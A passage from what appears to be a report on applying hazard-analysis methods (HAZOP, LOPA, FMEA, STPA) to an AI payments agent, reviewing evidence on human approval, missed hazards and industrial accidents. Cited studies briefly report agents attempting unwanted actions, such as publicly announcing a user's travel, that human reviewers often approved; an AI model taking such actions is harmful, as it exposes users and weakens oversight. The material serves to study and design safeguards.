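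Suppose one clerk makes the call-back for a change of bank details and later approves the first payment to the new account, and each check has a PFD of 0.1 on its own. Human reliability analysts have a rule of thumb for linked tasks. If a check would fail with probability $p$ alone, and it depends heavily on an earlier check that has failed, its probability of failure becomes $(1+p)/2$. The approval would then fail 55% of the time after a failed call-back. With 0.3 false changes accepted each year and no name check by the bank, the company would expect $0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.55 \approx 0.017$ thefts a year, above its target of 0.01. If the two checks were independent, they would both fail once in 100 times, and the company would expect 0.003 thefts a year.

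Adding human approval to an automatic check may also help very little. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so requiring approval from both would have cut the misses to 110.

### Designs that earn more credit

**Fewer, larger decisions.** Anthropic's users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but 3% of its requests for single actions. This shows that they pay attention, but not that they catch errors, since they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous. In Yan's study, however, an AI model let eight of the 18 actions through and referred the other ten to people, including all seven unwanted ones. People still approved 46% of the unwanted actions, no better than those who had to review all 18.

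The payments company could have ordinary code select unusual payments for the clerk. Suppose it selects 800 a year, and these include 15 of the 20 errors. Nearly 2% of the selected payments are then wrong, and the clerk can spend five minutes on each in 67 hours a year. If the selection misses a share $s$ of the errors and the clerk misses a share $m$ of the rest, the overall miss rate is

$$s + (1-s)m = 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.325$$

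That is better than the 73% the game players missed and takes a fifth of the time, but it still earns no credit, because selection alone misses a quarter of the errors. Changes of bank details are a better case because a simple rule can select every one of them, so $s$ is close to zero and the result depends on what the clerk does next.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

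| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

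A separate recorder supplied the log, so the reviewers didn't depend on the agent's account of what it had done. Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. Arranging them better may also have helped, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half of all requests in the test were unsafe, and reviewers using the best screen still approved nearly a quarter of those. A good screen alone is therefore unlikely to justify a credit for payments.

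A call-back to the supplier's old number gives the clerk evidence that a thief with a stolen mailbox doesn't control. It meets most of the conditions for a PFD of 0.1. Every change request is a clear signal to call, the instructions fit on a card, the payment can wait, and the supplier's answer establishes whether the request is genuine. The 0.1 in the fraud calculation is still an assumption, and the company should test it with false requests placed in the ordinary queue without warning. If the company doubles the observed error rate, as Bridges and colleagues suggest, it needs about 60 drills without a failure to support that figure.

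The most likely failure is that a busy clerk skips the call. Bridges and colleagues list devices that prevent such omissions in plants. One is a captive key, which an operator can remove from one valve only when that valve is in the safe position, and which then unlocks the next. They give it a PFD of 0.01. The supplier system could similarly send a one-time code to the phone number on file and refuse to save the new account until the clerk enters the code that the supplier reads out. The company would need its own tests to show that this check achieves 0.01, and a thief who had also taken over the phone would defeat it.

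**Seeded errors.** Many countries require airports to project fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, and screeners learn immediately when they have spotted one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, and telling the students afterwards where it was, helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In another experiment with two targets, the improvement for each target depended on how often the added displays contained it. Practice at catching missing decimal points may therefore not help a clerk notice a duplicate.

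For each kind of error to appear in 1% of payments, the company would need to plant about 400 of each kind a year. Five kinds would add 2,000 approvals, or 17 hours of work, which is little compared with the 333 hours already spent. Nobody knows whether the game players' 92% would carry over to clerks. Clerks should get feedback only on the planted errors, because hearing that each ordinary payment was fine would remind them how rare errors are.

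Other evidence is weaker. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms. Having two people search together did not help in that work, but Becker and colleagues cite another study in which a second reader did help.

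Even if planted errors don't make the clerk more alert, they serve as a proof test. If the clerk catches 24 of 40, the PFD is about 0.4, so the company can't justify claiming 0.1.

### The case for routine approval

A safeguard that gets no credit in a LOPA can still be worth paying for. If each error loses $2,500 and the clerk catches 27% of the 20 errors, approval prevents losses of about $13,500 a year, or $40 for every hour the clerk spends on it. That may be a good use of the clerk's time, depending on what else the clerk could do.

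People are also better at catching gross errors than these averages suggest. In Yan's study, people who were asked to approve every action stopped the agent about 80% of the time when it tried to announce publicly that the user was travelling. A clerk who knows the suppliers would probably question a $3 million payment to a firm that usually bills $30,000. In the same study, approval blocked more unwanted actions than standing rules that people wrote in advance. Most of the rule-writers had told the system to ask them each time, and they then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions it asked about.

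Approval makes a named person responsible, which suppliers and auditors may want and the law may require. But the company may then blame the clerk for an error the clerk had no realistic chance of catching. The clerk may not notice how weak the safeguard is. Yan's participants felt about equally in control whichever system they used, even though some systems protected them better than others.

The best argument for having a clerk approve every payment is that the company learns what the agent gets wrong, and this argument is strongest at the start. Three months of approvals would cover 10,000 payments, take 83 hours and include about five errors. The clerk might notice only one or two of them, so the company still needs the monthly reconciliation. It can then write rules for the errors it has found and have the clerk review only changes of bank details and unusual payments. Anthropic divided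 the work similarly when it replaced most of its approval prompts, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

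## How well hazard studies have worked in industry

Studying the three payment nodes would take six people about two days of meetings, so the finance director could reasonably ask whether hazard studies work. They work if teams find the hazards and finding them leads to fewer accidents. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested how well teams find hazards, and a competent team usually finds more than half of what later goes wrong. The evidence that hazard studies reduce accidents is much weaker, even though HAZOP has been in use for half a century.

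### What share of the hazards a team finds

Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), tested HAZOP and a method for analysing work tasks. The tests used three measures:

- **Reliability** is the number of hazards that one analyst or team found, divided by the number that everyone in the experiment found between them.
- **Coverage** is the number that one method found, divided by the number that all the methods found, counting only hazards of the kind that the method looks for.
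- **Validity** is the number of hazards in accident reports that the method also found, divided by the total number in those reports.

For example, if the payments company's records contained seven kinds of past fraud and error, and the HAZOP listed five of them, the HAZOP's validity would be 5/7, or 71%.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports that Suokas measured 89% coverage for HAZOP. Reliability reached 100% for hazards in only one of three experiments, and it fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted deviations and the standing conditions that make accidents more likely. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

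Reliability and coverage are measured by comparing analysts with each other, so neither falls when every analyst misses the same hazard. An accident can expose such a hazard, which may be why validity was lower than coverage. But accident reports leave out hazards that haven't hurt anybody yet, so the 71% isn't the share of all hazards that analysts found either.

Suokas attributes many of the omissions to HAZOP's search method, which is closer to a rule of thumb than to an algorithm. A guide word leads every team to consider "no flow", but each team has to think of the causes, and different people think of different ones.

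Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected descriptions of 51 accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants, and 18 more from a data bank. For each one, they judged which contributors a plant-wide analysis would have identified using HAZOP and three other methods, which examine mistakes in procedures, component failures and weaknesses in management.

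Overall validity was 0.55. It was 0.66 for physical causes, 0.49 for human causes, and 0.33 for management and information. Suokas and Pyy already knew what had gone wrong when they made these judgments, so the figures may be too high.

The 0.33 matters most for office work, because a payments workflow has hardly any physical parts. The causes and weak safeguards in the worksheet for changing bank details included failures of information and management, such as a record with no field for a start date and an edit log that nobody reads. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover such factors mostly in general terms, which would produce entries like "poor communication" that nobody can act on.

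A payments HAZOP could do better than 0.33, because information is the process in an accounts department and the team applies guide words to it directly. In a plant, information flows around the process that the team is studying. However, misdiagnosis of the state of the process was among the hardest contributors to identify, and agents do this too, for example when they read an error message as success and so mistake the state of the supplier's record.

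A hazard study can miss many of the contributors to accidents and still be useful, because most accidents need several. If an accident needs three, and a study has a 55% chance of identifying each one, it identifies at least one of them in $1 - 0.45^3 \approx 91\%$ of accidents. If the chance is 33%, the result is about 70%. These figures optimistically assume that the misses are independent. The study prevents an accident only if the company acts on what it found and removing that one contributor is enough.

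### Using a second team to estimate what is missing

To find hazards its study missed before they cause accidents, a company can have two teams study the same process separately and compare their lists. Caseley and colleagues had an unusual chance to make such a comparison when Britain's Ministry of Defence paid two contractors to develop competing designs for the same piece of equipment. The contractors worked to the same requirements and safety standard, and spent almost the same time on the early safety tasks (344 and 350 hours).

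At the end of this phase, one contractor had listed 40 hazards and the other 41. An independent safety auditor found that 35 hazards appeared on both lists, so the contractors had identified 46 different hazards between them. Some of the missed hazards look obvious in hindsight. For example, one contractor missed excessive vibration, and the other missed inadequate ventilation.

Biologists use a similar comparison, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back. If half of a second catch has tags, then the first catch was probably about half of the population. For hazards, the formula is

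$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_1 \times N_2}{N_{12}}$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers that each team found and $N_{12}$ is the number that both found. For the two contractors, this gives $40 \times 41 / 35 \approx 46.9$. Since they had found 46 between them, the estimate suggests that both had missed only about one. Each contractor alone had found about 85% to 88% of the estimated total.

The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, and the estimate is too low when some are much harder to find than others. Suppose a process has 40 easy hazards and 40 hard ones, and each team finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team then lists 40 hazards, and about 33 appear on both lists. The formula estimates a total of 49, but there are 80. This problem probably affected the estimate from the two contractors to some extent, because both used HAZOP, checklists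 and experience of similar projects.

The formula will instead overestimate the total if a group of clerks looks mainly for fraud and a group of engineers looks mainly for software faults, because the two groups will find few of the same hazards.

The estimate also depends on who decides which hazards match. Midway through the project, a different auditor had matched only 22 of the contractors' hazards, out of 64. Excluding some optional features that the ministry later dropped, the figure was 22 out of 56. The contractors' lists had improved by the end, but the later auditor may also have been more willing to treat two descriptions as the same hazard.

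The payments company could split its six people into two groups for the bank-details node. Suppose one group finds ten hazards, the other finds 12, and eight of them match. Together they have found 14, and the formula estimates a total of 15. If a stricter reader accepts only six matches, the number found rises to 16 and the estimate to 20. A large gap between the number found and the estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a small gap is weaker evidence that the search is complete. A language model could also serve as the second group, as long as somebody removes its invented scenarios before counting.

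The two contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 hazards they both identified (65.7%). They differed by one level on seven, by two levels on three, and by three levels on two, which one contractor considered negligible and the other catastrophic. Some of these disagreements reflected real differences between the designs, since one used more toxic materials. In the payments company's table, a loss one band higher is allowed only a tenth as often, so a one-level disagreement changes the protection a scenario needs by a factor of ten.

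### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have tested hazard studies on work that is more like office work than running a refinery is. Most of these tests concern failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways each step could fail and scores each failure.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) studied a clinic service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Much of the work is administrative, such as obtaining patient lists, inviting patients, booking appointments and recording test results. One group of five staff spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA. A similar group spent two hours on the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks questions such as what would happen if nobody obtained the patient list. Both groups had the same facilitators and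 process map.

The FMEA found 72 risks and SWIFT found 61, but fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. At most 30 of SWIFT's risks matched, so the capture-recapture formula gives a total of at least $61 \times 72 / 30 \approx 146$. This estimate is very rough because one group sometimes split a risk that the other treated as one. Different people used each method, so the comparison can't show whether the people or the methods caused the disagreement. The risks they found also overlapped little with those the service already knew about from incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings.

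Participants in the shorter workshop found nearly as many risks as those in the longer one, so a company with little time might do better to hold two short studies with different people than one long study.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two FMEAs on the use of two antibiotics with a hospital trust's incident reports. The FMEA teams mapped the process accurately. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, the teams had foreseen the types of 13. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. A HAZOP team would have been more likely to think of these, because HAZOP's first guide word is "no".

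The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Incident reporting systems miss many events, so the true frequency may lie between the two. Either way, the teams couldn't reliably estimate frequency from experience, which is another reason to measure an agent's error rate with trials.

Shebl and colleagues also criticise the way FMEA ranks failures. A team typically scores severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores. A failure with a severity of 3 and a probability of 8 gets the same result as one with a severity of 8 and a probability of 3, if both are equally hard to detect. The scores only put failures in order, so an 8 isn't twice as severe as a 4, and multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. LOPA avoids this problem because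 it multiplies a frequency by probabilities instead of multiplying ranking scores.

In radiotherapy, *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* found that one centre's FMEA had failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents. The results of these studies are easier to compare side by side:

| Study | What the researchers compared the analysis with | Share found |
|---|---|---|
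| Suokas, HAZOP | Hazards that other methods found | 89% |
| Caseley and colleagues, each contractor | Estimated total from both contractors | 85% to 88% |
| Suokas, HAZOP | Accident reports | 71% |
| *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* | 38 radiotherapy incidents | 66% |
| Shebl and colleagues, FMEA | 22 medication incidents | 59% |
| Suokas and Pyy, four methods | Contributors to 69 incidents | 55% |

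The studies that used real incidents gave lower figures than those that compared analysts with each other. Their samples were small and they counted different things, but the pattern suggests that agreement among a company's experts doesn't prove they have found every hazard.

Missed hazards also affect how to read a layer of protection analysis (LOPA). If a study finds two thirds of the ways to lose money, and all of them are equally costly, perfect protection against the ones it found still leaves a third of the losses.

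Incident records can fill some of the gaps. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a reporting system that links each incident to the existing analysis. In a trial of more than 15 months, it helped analysts identify 16 failures they had missed. The payments team could do the same by checking which worksheet row, if any, already covered each wrong or blocked payment.

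### Whether the studies prevent accidents

The largest set of figures on this comes from Duguid (2008), in *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, which classifies about 1,000 major incidents. Duguid recorded whether each one involved a missing or inadequate HAZOP:

| Period | Share of incidents with a missing or poor HAZOP |
|---|---|
| 1940 to 1969 | 60% |
| 1970s | 40% |
| 1980s | 37% |
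| 1990s | 33% |
| 2000 to 2005 | 27% |

Duguid warns that the first and last periods contain less than half as many incidents as each decade between them. The 60% is also hard to interpret because HAZOP barely existed before 1970, so most plants in that row could not have had one.

Since the 1970s, the share had fallen in both main industries, from 40% to 15% in petroleum but only from 45% to 43% in chemicals. Duguid concludes that HAZOP can be very effective and that the chemical industry has a lot of catching up to do.

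This reading is plausible, but shares of incidents don't measure accident rates. Suppose an industry has 100 incidents in one decade, 40 of them involving a poor HAZOP. In the next decade, 40 incidents again involve a poor HAZOP, but other incidents rise from 60 to 108. The share involving a poor HAZOP falls from 40% to 27%, although the industry has become more dangerous. Similarly, the chemical industry's share could have stayed near 45% while its accidents of every kind halved.

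To learn whether a good HAZOP prevents accidents, a researcher would also need to know how many plants have a poor one. If $s$ is the share of incidents that happen at plants with a poor HAZOP, and $q$ is the share of all plants that have one, then a plant with a poor HAZOP has

$$\frac{s/(1-s)}{q/(1-q)}$$

times as many incidents as a plant with a good one. Take $s = 0.27$. If 10% of plants have a poor HAZOP, those plants have 3.3 times as many incidents as the others. If 27% do, the quality of the HAZOP makes no difference. Duguid's database contains only incidents, so it can't provide $q$.

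Even a reliable difference between plants would not prove that HAZOP caused it. Companies that do careful studies probably also train their staff better and replace worn equipment sooner. The accidents may also have changed. In the chemical industry, the share of major incidents that involved runaway reactions rose from 32% before 1990 to 47% afterwards, and these reactions are rarely a serious problem in refineries. An investigator who knows how a tank exploded can also easily see what the HAZOP team should have asked. This hindsight also affects Duguid's estimate that an adequate HAZOP would have caught 70% of the design errors.

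#### The effect of regulation

The American rules could have provided a better test, but controlled evaluations of them are hard to find. OSHA has required hazard analysis since 1992 to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a related rule, the Risk Management Program, to protect people and the environment outside the plant. Duguid's shares were already falling before 1992 and show no obvious change in the trend afterwards.

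The closest evidence comes from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Baybutt (2016), in *Process Safety Incidents*, analysed 68 of its completed investigations, 28 of which concerned processes under OSHA's rule. The types of problem did not become less common over time. Baybutt concludes that the rules are "seriously deficient" and that companies can't rely on complying with them. *Causes of Process Safety Incidents*, a summary of the same research by Baybutt's firm, Primatech, reports an average of five problems per incident and gives a systemic weakness in how companies manage process safety as the likely reason. Primatech sells training and consulting in hazard analysis, and the sample leaves out every plant where the rule may have prevented an accident.

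The rule also leaves out some hazardous processes. CSB's *Investigations with findings related to modernization of process safety management* lists accidents that led the agency to recommend changes. In 2013, an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed twelve volunteer firefighters and members of the public. The depot stored fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate, and the CSB then recommended adding it to OSHA's list of chemicals. Accidents in unlisted processes can't show whether the required studies work, but they do show the danger of deciding in advance that a process is too ordinary to study.

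Better data is becoming available. Since 2020, every fixed facility in the United States has had to report accidental releases that cause death, serious injury or more than $1 million in property damage. Because OSHA's rule applies only above set quantities, a researcher could use these reports to compare accident rates at plants just above and just below the limits, but would first have to count the plants below the limits.

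The finance director doesn't need to wait for that research. Nine hours of meetings for six people take 54 hours of staff time, which costs $5,400 at an illustrative $100 an hour. Preventing one $600,000 theft would save more than 100 times that amount, so the meetings are worth holding if they have a 1% chance of preventing one. The safeguards the team recommends cost much more than the meetings, and the company can judge each of those separately.

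### What accident investigators keep finding

Analyses of US Chemical Safety Board reports disagree about how often hazard studies are to blame. Baybutt found deficiencies in every case where a company had done a process hazard analysis (PHA). Some PHAs had missed the accident scenario, and some had listed safeguards that were too general or relied on procedures. *Systematic Analysis and Learning from Process Safety Incidents*, which covers more than 75 final reports, ranks hazard analysis among the three most common types of violation, along with equipment condition and the quality of process information.

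In contrast, *From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 later incidents and did not find hazard analysis to be the primary factor in any of them. The most common primary factors were equipment integrity failures (22 incidents) and human and organisational factors (19).

Much of this disagreement comes from the methods. Al-Douri and colleagues used short summaries of accidents that the CSB had not fully investigated, and these may not mention the plant's hazard study. They also defined the primary factor as the one that led directly to the incident. A poor hazard study is seldom that factor, because if it misses a corroded pipe, for example, the direct cause is the corrosion. Baybutt used full investigations, but almost any hazard study will look deficient after an accident it should have prevented.

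Individual cases are more useful for learning what goes wrong. The CSB paper *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) describes hazards that remain "either undetected or unappreciated" because companies misapply the methods.

Some companies never study the dangerous activity. In 2017, a tank exploded at a Packaging Corporation of America paper mill in Louisiana while people were welding nearby. Workers had tested the air around the water piping but not inside the tank. Safety+Health's *CSB releases final report on 2017 hot work explosion in Louisiana* reports that the CSB concluded the company could have prevented the explosion by, among other things, analysing the hazards of the gas system that included the tank. In Baybutt's sample, more than 60% of the incidents involved non-routine operations, which is another reason for the payments company to study month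 end and the morning after an outage.

In other cases, the team finds the hazard but the company doesn't control it. The trade magazine ISHN reports that before a 2015 explosion at an ExxonMobil refinery, two hazard analyses had considered a flammable mixture igniting in the equipment where it occurred, but the refinery had no effective safeguards in place. ISHN also reports that after a fatal explosion at a Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, the CSB found that the company had not effectively completed a recommendation intended to protect the vessel that ruptured. CSB (2022) also lists recommendations from hazard analyses among the safety issues in an accident at Kuraray America.

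The HAZOP at the ExxonMobil refinery would have scored well on validity because it had identified the accident, but the accident still happened. The experiments on finding hazards are therefore weak evidence about prevention. Rushton and colleagues surveyed offshore operators and found a likely reason that recommendations go unfinished. At a large majority of the companies, the operating side or the project engineer declared the HAZOP and its actions complete, and only a small minority had a second party verify this. In the payments company, the engineer who built the agent shouldn't be the only person who can close the actions on the worksheet. Someone else should try to make the forbidden edit and confirm that the system blocks it.

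Teams also accept reassuring data without checking where it applies. Seven workers died at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, when a heat exchanger nearly 40 years old burst because hydrogen had weakened its steel. Tesoro, like others in the industry, had relied on published curves to predict this kind of damage. The CSB found the curves unreliable because they drew on past experience that might not reflect actual operating conditions. According to ISHN, the refinery's hazard analyses had also repeatedly failed to ensure that the company controlled the hazards of starting up the unit. A vendor's benchmark results could mislead a payments team in the same way if the vendor's test invoices are cleaner than the ones the team handles.

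Teams also often reject a severe scenario as "double jeopardy", meaning that several independent failures would have to happen at once. AIChE lists this among ten common omissions. Past disasters have usually involved several failures, and the failures don't have to start at the same time. At Buncefield, the missing padlock had already disabled the last safeguard, so one more failure was enough to cause the disaster. A payments team may still drop a scenario that requires several unrelated failures, but only after asking whether one of them could already be present unnoticed.

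Many studies' records are too sparse to learn from later. Some of the offshore operators recorded only the items that needed action. If an accident happens later, such a record doesn't show whether the team missed the scenario or discussed it and trusted a safeguard. The payments team should therefore also record each deviation it dismissed and the reason.

### Errors in LOPA studies

LOPA is easy to do badly. After Buncefield, British fuel storage companies used it to decide how much protection their tanks needed against overfilling. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 of these studies for the safety regulator, seven in detail. They worked from the documents alone and caution that some of their criticisms may therefore be wrong.

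None of the 15 studies explained how the analysts had identified the initiating events, so a reader could not tell whether any were missing. The most common fault was taking numbers from a standard's tables without showing that they suited the site. Only one study tested how much its answer depended on an assumption.

Several studies counted the same advantage more than once. For example, analysts assumed that nobody was likely to be near the tank during an explosion because few people worked there, then used the same low staffing to reduce the chance of a death. Many studies also failed to show that their protection layers were independent. One company treated failure of the tank gauge as an initiating event, then counted the gauge's own alarms as protection against it. The gauge and its alarms had both failed at Buncefield, the accident that prompted the studies.

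The same company multiplied its result by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for fire alarms and emergency procedures. Chambers and colleagues would remove both factors, which would make the estimated frequency ten times higher. However, they thought the company's failure rate for the gauge was too high, so its errors partly cancelled out.

Guidance alone did not solve these problems. The British standards for fuel storage sites, published in December 2009, took account of the review, and companies then submitted new studies. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) reports that a second review found many of the same faults, including poor data, shared components and weak treatment of human error. The regulator had asked for a list of the people who took part in each study, and none of the lists included a human factors specialist.

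Some of the new studies used an error probability of 0.001 for operators, which the regulator's experts regarded as very low and in need of strong evidence. If the payments company used that figure for the clerk's call-back, the fraud calculation would give $0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.00003$ thefts a year, or one every 33,000 years. With the original 0.1, it gave one every 333 years, though the clerk would be equally reliable in both cases.

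Chambers and Pearson also describe an engineer who did not know where the company's error probabilities came from, only that the company had always used them. A second source doesn't always help, because published tables are often copied from one another. Two sources that give exactly the same value may well have a single origin. The payments team should record next to each number who measured it, when and on what system, or that it is a guess.

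Despite their errors, most of the studies in the first review led to sensible decisions. Eleven of the 15 recommended a new or better system to prevent overfilling, which Chambers and colleagues considered a good position given the uncertainties. This supports Bridges and colleagues' advice to trust comparisons between designs more than calculated frequencies.

The risk is greater when a study concludes that a company needs to do nothing. One company's only submission for a jet fuel tank was an annotated spreadsheet, whose figures implied that the existing protection was enough. Chambers and colleagues found possible errors in the spreadsheet, and correcting them could mean that the tank needed an automatic shutdown system. The company later decided to install one. A payments company should have an outsider check any LOPA that finds the existing safeguards sufficient, because nobody inside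 the company has a reason to look for mistakes in it.

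## Trials on AI systems and the comparison with STPA

Researchers have applied HAZOP, LOPA and a newer method called STPA to several AI systems. Nearly all of this work was done on paper or on prototypes, so it is better evidence of how to do a study than of how many losses a study would prevent.

### A self-driving factory vehicle

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) describes a trial, funded by Britain's HSE, that used HAZOP and LOPA together on an AI system. The system uses cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to steer a small flatbed vehicle that carries materials between machines in a factory. Chambers also drew a fault tree and carried out an FMECA, a version of FMEA that ranks how critical each failure is.

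The HAZOP used guide words meant for AI. The last column here is illustrative.

| Guide word | Deviation by the vehicle | Equivalent for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | It takes a reflective floor for open space | It reads a credit note as a bill |
| Bias amplification | It detects dark objects less reliably | It misreads handwritten invoices more often than printed ones |
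| Overconfidence | It overrates its clearance and tries a risky manoeuvre | It accepts a doubtful match instead of referring it to a clerk |
| Drift | It moves erratically as its surroundings change | It makes more errors as suppliers adopt new invoice layouts |
| Generalisation failure | It responds wrongly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles | It mishandles its first invoice in a new currency |

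A team using the standard guide words could find some of these anyway. "Other than", applied to the data the agent reads, covers most misinterpretations. "Drift" adds more, because the standard words for time cover when a single action happens, not whether the agent gets worse over several months. "Bias amplification" also helps, because it prompts the team to look for a group of invoices whose errors an average error rate would hide.

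Teams should use the new words sparingly. Applying all five to the seven relevant parameters at the bank-details node would add 35 combinations, which would take more than five hours at nine minutes each. Asking each word only once at a node would take about 45 minutes.

The FMECA has the weakness that Shebl and colleagues criticised in hospitals. Chambers gives malicious interference with the vehicle's sensors the maximum severity of 10, but the overall score for this hazard is $10 \times 2 \times 8 = 160$. A planning fault that leads to poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys scores $7 \times 4 \times 6 = 168$, so a company that worked down the list would deal with it first.

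### Checking the vehicle's LOPA

In the first LOPA scenario, the navigation AI drifts and the vehicle hits an object. Chambers assumes that the initiating event happens 0.1 times a year and credits four layers:

| Layer | PFD | Note on independence |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's own anomaly detection | 0.1 | It may fail with the main AI if both learned from similar data |
| An operator's remote override | 0.1 | The operator may be tired or slow |
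| A second, lidar-based collision avoidance system | 0.01 | It uses a different type of sensor and a different algorithm |
| A hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 | It doesn't depend on the AI software, but an operator has to press it |

The frequency of a collision is then

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.000001$$

or once in a million years. The target is once in 100,000 years, so the vehicle appears to pass with a factor of ten to spare.

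However, two of the layers need the operator, and the anomaly detection may share training data with the AI it is watching. Crediting the operator once and dropping the doubtful layer gives

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or once in 10,000 years, which is ten times more often than the target allows. Either correction alone would leave the result exactly on target, so a reviewer who noticed only one of the problems would still pass the vehicle.

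Even one credit for the operator is generous. Bridges and colleagues accept a PFD of 0.1 on judgment alone only if the person has at least 15 minutes to respond, and somebody watching a vehicle roll towards a pallet has seconds. Without the operator, the estimate is one collision in 1,000 years. The second collision avoidance system also differs less from the main AI than the note suggests, because the main AI uses lidar as well as cameras. If the second system deserved one credit instead of two, the estimate would be one collision in 100 years. Tests on the actual equipment might justify a better figure.

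The second scenario has a similar problem. A person walks into the vehicle's path once in ten years, and four layers reduce this to one collision in ten million years, against a target of one in a million years. One of the layers is a fence, which can help only before the person reaches the path. If the starting frequency includes only people who got past the fence, crediting the fence as a layer counts its effect twice. Without credit for the fence and the vehicle's anomaly detection, the result is one collision in 100,000 years, again ten times the target rate.

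Chambers concludes that analysts can't assume independence and that AI failures can spread across software boundaries, but these doubts don't change the numbers they appear beside. A payments team could easily do the same by writing "may share the agent's weaknesses" next to an AI checker and still multiplying by 0.1. If a team doubts a layer's independence, it should remove the credit until somebody has tested the layer.

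It could also switch to a fault tree, which starts from the accident and works back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends fault trees where analysts can't ignore dependencies between layers. In Chambers's own tree, insufficient or biased training data appears under both path planning and obstacle detection, which shows that one cause could produce both failures.

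Chambers labels the worksheets "conceptual", and they contain no measured failure rates from a working vehicle. The study also left out hardware faults, so it isn't surprising that it found most of the AI-related hazards came from data and algorithms. The exercise shows that an engineer can fill in the usual forms for a system with AI in it, but also how easily the completed forms can be too favourable.

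### HAZOP on the development of an AI model

Chambers studied a finished vehicle. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extended HAZOP to the way people build the AI. They tried their method, HILLS, on an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and enter it, concentrating on the part that recognises objects in camera images. HILLS has three levels:

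- **The whole system.** The team applies ordinary guide words to hardware, software and data. For example, "no action" means that the vehicle does nothing and the current pushes it off course. One cause is that the camera sends no data, and one remedy is a separate guidance system that uses sound.
- **The development of the model.** The nodes include collecting data, labelling it and choosing settings. Some guide words change their meaning, so "less" now means too little data and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting.
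- **The inside of the model.** The team asks how the model's internal layers could fail, for instance by extracting the wrong features from an image.

Qi and colleagues call a problem at the two lower levels a *latent hazard*, because it can't harm anything until it affects what the vehicle does. They then link the levels. For example, a person labels images wrongly, the model's accuracy falls, and the vehicle fails to turn away from an obstacle.

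A company that rents a language model can't inspect the labels or the layers, so it can use little of what Qi and colleagues describe at the lower levels. But the payments company has its own small development process, in which an engineer writes instructions, chooses examples and assembles test invoices. Applying the guide word "part of" to the test invoices might reveal that none are handwritten, and applying "other than" to the instructions might reveal that the live agent is running last month's version.

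### How STPA works

HAZOP looks for departures from a design intent. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, treats safety as a problem of control. A *controller* is a person, team or program that makes decisions, issues *control actions* such as "cancel this payment", and receives *feedback* about what is happening. A loss can follow if a controller issues the wrong action or acts on wrong information, even if every component works.

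Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe four steps:

1. List the losses that matter and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system, such as two aircraft flying too close together. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, in this case that aircraft must keep a minimum distance.
2. Draw the control structure, with each controller, its control actions and the feedback it receives.
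3. For each control action, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. For each unsafe action, ask why it might happen.

For the third step, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) uses four questions to check whether a hazard could result if the controller doesn't take an action, takes it when it is unsafe, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time.

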